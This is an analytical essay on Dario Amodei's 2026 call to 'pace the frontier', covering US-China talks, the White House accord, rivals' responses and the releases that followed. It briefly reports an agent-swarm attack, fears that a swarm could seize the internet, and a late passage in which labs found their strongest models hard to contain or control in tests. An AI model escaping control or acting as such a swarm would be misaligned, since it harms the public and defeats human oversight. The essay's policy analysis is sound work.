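*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published the following weekend, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is that the Hugging Face attack had persuaded Amodei that a more capable but no better behaved swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

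The forecast is frightening, but hundreds of billions of dollars is less than investors would soon pay for Anthropic alone. The most immediate danger he describes would not by itself outweigh the potential gains from AI, so his case depends on what might happen as the agents became more powerful.

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He now thinks even one or two extra years of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps.

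| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts with access like an employee's check a company's safety practices and report incidents | Anthropic, which commits to this alone |
| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress | Other companies in democracies, with help from their governments |
| Global coordination | Agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as possible | The United States and other democratic governments |

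Anthropic's only unconditional promise was to let outsiders observe its work. Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models, but he did not say how fast Anthropic would go or name a model it would delay. He also wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He noted that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

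A promise of this kind requires little sacrifice, so it is weak evidence that fear had overcome the desire for gain. It could still be useful. The histories of the hydrogen bomb and missile defence suggest that rivals will hold back only if they can check on each other, which evaluators inside every company might make possible. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds that Anthropic has broken a promise can report it, but can't fine the company or stop a training run.

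### A slowdown no longer than the lead

Under the plan, democracies can slow down by themselves only as far as America's lead over China allows. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the argument that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects could overtake them. Amodei thinks those projects would take risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and could let China dominate democracies militarily even if nothing went wrong.

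If American companies slow down alone, the time they gain before Chinese companies catch up can't exceed their lead. Suppose they are eight months ahead and start working at half speed, while Chinese companies carry on as before. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 16 months. By then the Americans have made eight months' worth of progress, so they have gained eight months. At three-quarters speed the lead would last 32 months, but the Americans would make 24 months' worth of progress and would again have gained eight.

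The best Chinese models appear to be some months behind the best American ones. If so, American companies can't get the one or two years Amodei wants just by using up their lead, and China would also have to slow down. It might do so partly on its own, because developers who copy the leader have less to copy when the leader slows down. Amodei also relies on export controls that keep advanced chips out of China. Anthropic had earlier called computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI and argued that democracies mainly needed to avoid squandering their advantage in it.

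These controls may make a slowdown safer for the United States, but they could make China less willing to join one. A policy meant to buy time for safety would look to Beijing much like one meant to make American dominance permanent. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if they thought American companies were close to human-level AI. Katzke and Futerman make the same argument about superintelligence.

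Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's letter. Amodei worries that AI will escape human control, but when he discusses China, he expects AI to obey the Chinese state. The contradiction is only partial, because Amodei says China would run the same risks of losing control. But the higher those risks are, the less likely a Chinese victory is to give China an AI it could use to dominate others.

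### Support from rivals

Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too, according to Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*. Musk also responded favourably, Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. A company in the lead might well favor a limit on the pace of development, because it would keep its position. This explains Amodei's support better than Altman's or Musk's, since a company that is behind has more to lose from such a limit. But neither Altman nor Musk had to do anything immediately, and they lost nothing by praising a limit that nobody had imposed.

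Karpf also complains that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public sale of shares. Altman did put off OpenAI's until the company could "make confident safety decisions", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The delay postponed OpenAI's access to public investors, who can provide enormous sums, but the company was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion for the race from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

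### The Trump–Xi summit

The US government's main objection to slowing down was already well known. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent regarded a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger, and Amodei wrote in his letter that he agreed. Yet after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", Brookings reports. China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue.

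An agreement between two AI powers to keep their best models from terrorists and criminals would restrain other people without limiting what either power built itself. Their reason for wanting one is similar to Matthew Meselson's 1969 argument that the United States should want to stop weaker countries from acquiring germ weapons.

Xi came to Washington in late September, about two weeks after Amodei's letter. He and Trump agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In his later essay, Amodei applauds the channel, which he describes as a hotline for reporting incidents. According to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. The reported results did not include a limit on training, a pause or an inspection system.

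*China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (People's Daily Online, 2026) said the visit produced an agreement to build a relationship of strategic stability. In arms control, "strategic stability" usually means that neither side could gain by striking first, but the article applied the term to US-China relations in general.

A hotline could be valuable if a swarm of agents escaped from a laboratory in one country and the other mistook it for an attack. Rivals also tend to agree on hotlines first. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty against atmospheric nuclear tests that summer, but they did not limit missile defences until 1972. The AI channel didn't require either government to give anything up, and it is therefore weak evidence of whether the two will eventually restrain themselves.

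### The White House accord

Four days after meeting Xi at the White House, Trump gathered the heads of the technology companies there. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu reports that the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely.

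The accord extended part of Amodei's first step to his main competitors, at least on paper, but left out the second. No company agreed to limit its rate of progress. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump promised that day not to "stifle" a technology he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution.

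The president talked mainly about the potential gains from AI, while Bessent talked mainly about the rival. Both could reject a slowdown without denying that AI was dangerous. The government had suspended particular models that summer when it thought they were risky, but it had not accepted a general limit, which would have affected the whole industry.

### Bargaining for a deal, or prohibiting superintelligence

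Amodei's plan allows American companies to slow down somewhat before China agrees to anything. Peter Salib, who co-wrote *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, proposes using trade pressure to secure a mutual deal. This idea is attractive because it gives leaders a reason not to race whatever they think of the risk, since even those who consider loss of control a fantasy can still worry about exports.

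In the earlier example with a 5% risk of catastrophe, racing alone was worth 80 to a state and mutual restraint was worth 60. A penalty of more than 20 would therefore make restraint the better choice if the other side was certain to discover the cheating. If the other side had only an even chance of discovering it, the penalty would have to exceed 40, a large fraction of the 100 that winning was worth.

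The trade measures under discussion in September were tiny by comparison, and they would ease trade rather than restrict it. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments promised to keep working on tariff cuts for $30 billion of goods. Even a 50% tariff on all those goods would cost only $15 billion a year, less than 2% of annual American spending on data centres. Salib's approach would require threatening much more of the two countries' trade. China could make such threats too, as it did in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earths. That might be an advantage, since a mutual deal also needs a way to hold the United States to its commitments.

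People who favour prohibition think slowing down is not enough. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, co-wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Unlike the Sanders-Casar bill, the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions for lifting its prohibition.

| | Slowing within a lead | A deal through trade pressure | Prohibition |
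|---|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Very fast improvement | Whatever both governments agreed to stop | Work on superintelligence |
| When it could resume | When safety work catches up or the lead runs out | When the deal ends | After 20 years, after scientific and public agreement, or never |
| Whether China must agree | Not at first | Yes | Yes, for the ban to work worldwide |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects prohibition and even a pause. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, because AI would bring great benefits, and because he believes that companies can build it safely. The last two reasons would apply even without a rival such as China, so Amodei, unlike Truman in his seven-minute meeting, openly gives the technology's value as a reason to continue.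 He adds that Anthropic would stop if it decided that AI could not be made safe.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Amodei asserts this belief in safety without arguing for it. In his view, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example, and the example is not good enough to justify the race. But he agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions.

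The two camps have moved closer on recursive self-improvement. Amodei's November essay proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress that same month. Amodei's limit and Casar's ban would both interfere with what is probably the fastest route to superintelligence. This would be a more serious sacrifice than admitting evaluators, particularly for Anthropic, if Mowshowitz is right that its business plan depends on recursive self-improvement.

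Amodei's legal proposals are also some evidence that he is sincere. A company that only wanted to look responsible might ask for a mild federal law that overrode stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits. Amodei, as quoted by Mowshowitz, wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. These rules would cost Anthropic money, but Congress had not passed them as of early December. Amodei feared that a swarm might be able to seize the internet 6 to 12 months after September, which could be as early as March 2027.

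### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic had at least partly kept its one unconditional promise. Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. METR also used some of Anthropic's internal data to examine how fast the company was progressing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. There was therefore no sign of a slowdown a month after Amodei called for one.

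Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it thought publication could help other developers go faster. But if Anthropic won't show competitors how fast it is moving, competitors will find it hard to trust that it has slowed down. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem with arms inspections.

The companies also kept releasing stronger models. Meta introduced its most capable ones on 12 October, less than two weeks after signing the White House accord. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). On 10 November Musk predicted that xAI's next major model would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months (*Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, International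 Business Times UK, 2026). Anthropic completed its record share sale and kept its very large commitments to buy computing power.

On 9 November, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed another agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, also signed. The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the governments whose rivalry matters most, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

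The best evidence that fear was affecting decisions came from inside the AI companies. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their strongest models could be safely released. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

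A company that withholds a model gives up revenue, but it doesn't necessarily slow its progress. It can still use the model to speed up its research by having it write code and run experiments. It may even extend its lead, because rivals can't study the model. Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Stopping training would be a much larger concession, and neither company had announced that it would do so.

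Twelve weeks was too short a time to show that the calls had failed. Companies had begun work on many of the autumn's models before Amodei wrote his letter, and nobody outside the companies can tell what they would have released without it. The second and third steps of his plan depended on laws and agreements that did not yet exist. A company willing to slow down only under a common rule would have behaved much as Anthropic did, but so would one that never intended to slow down. The difference would become clear only if Congress came close to passing a binding limit and the companies had to decide whether to support it or lobby against it.
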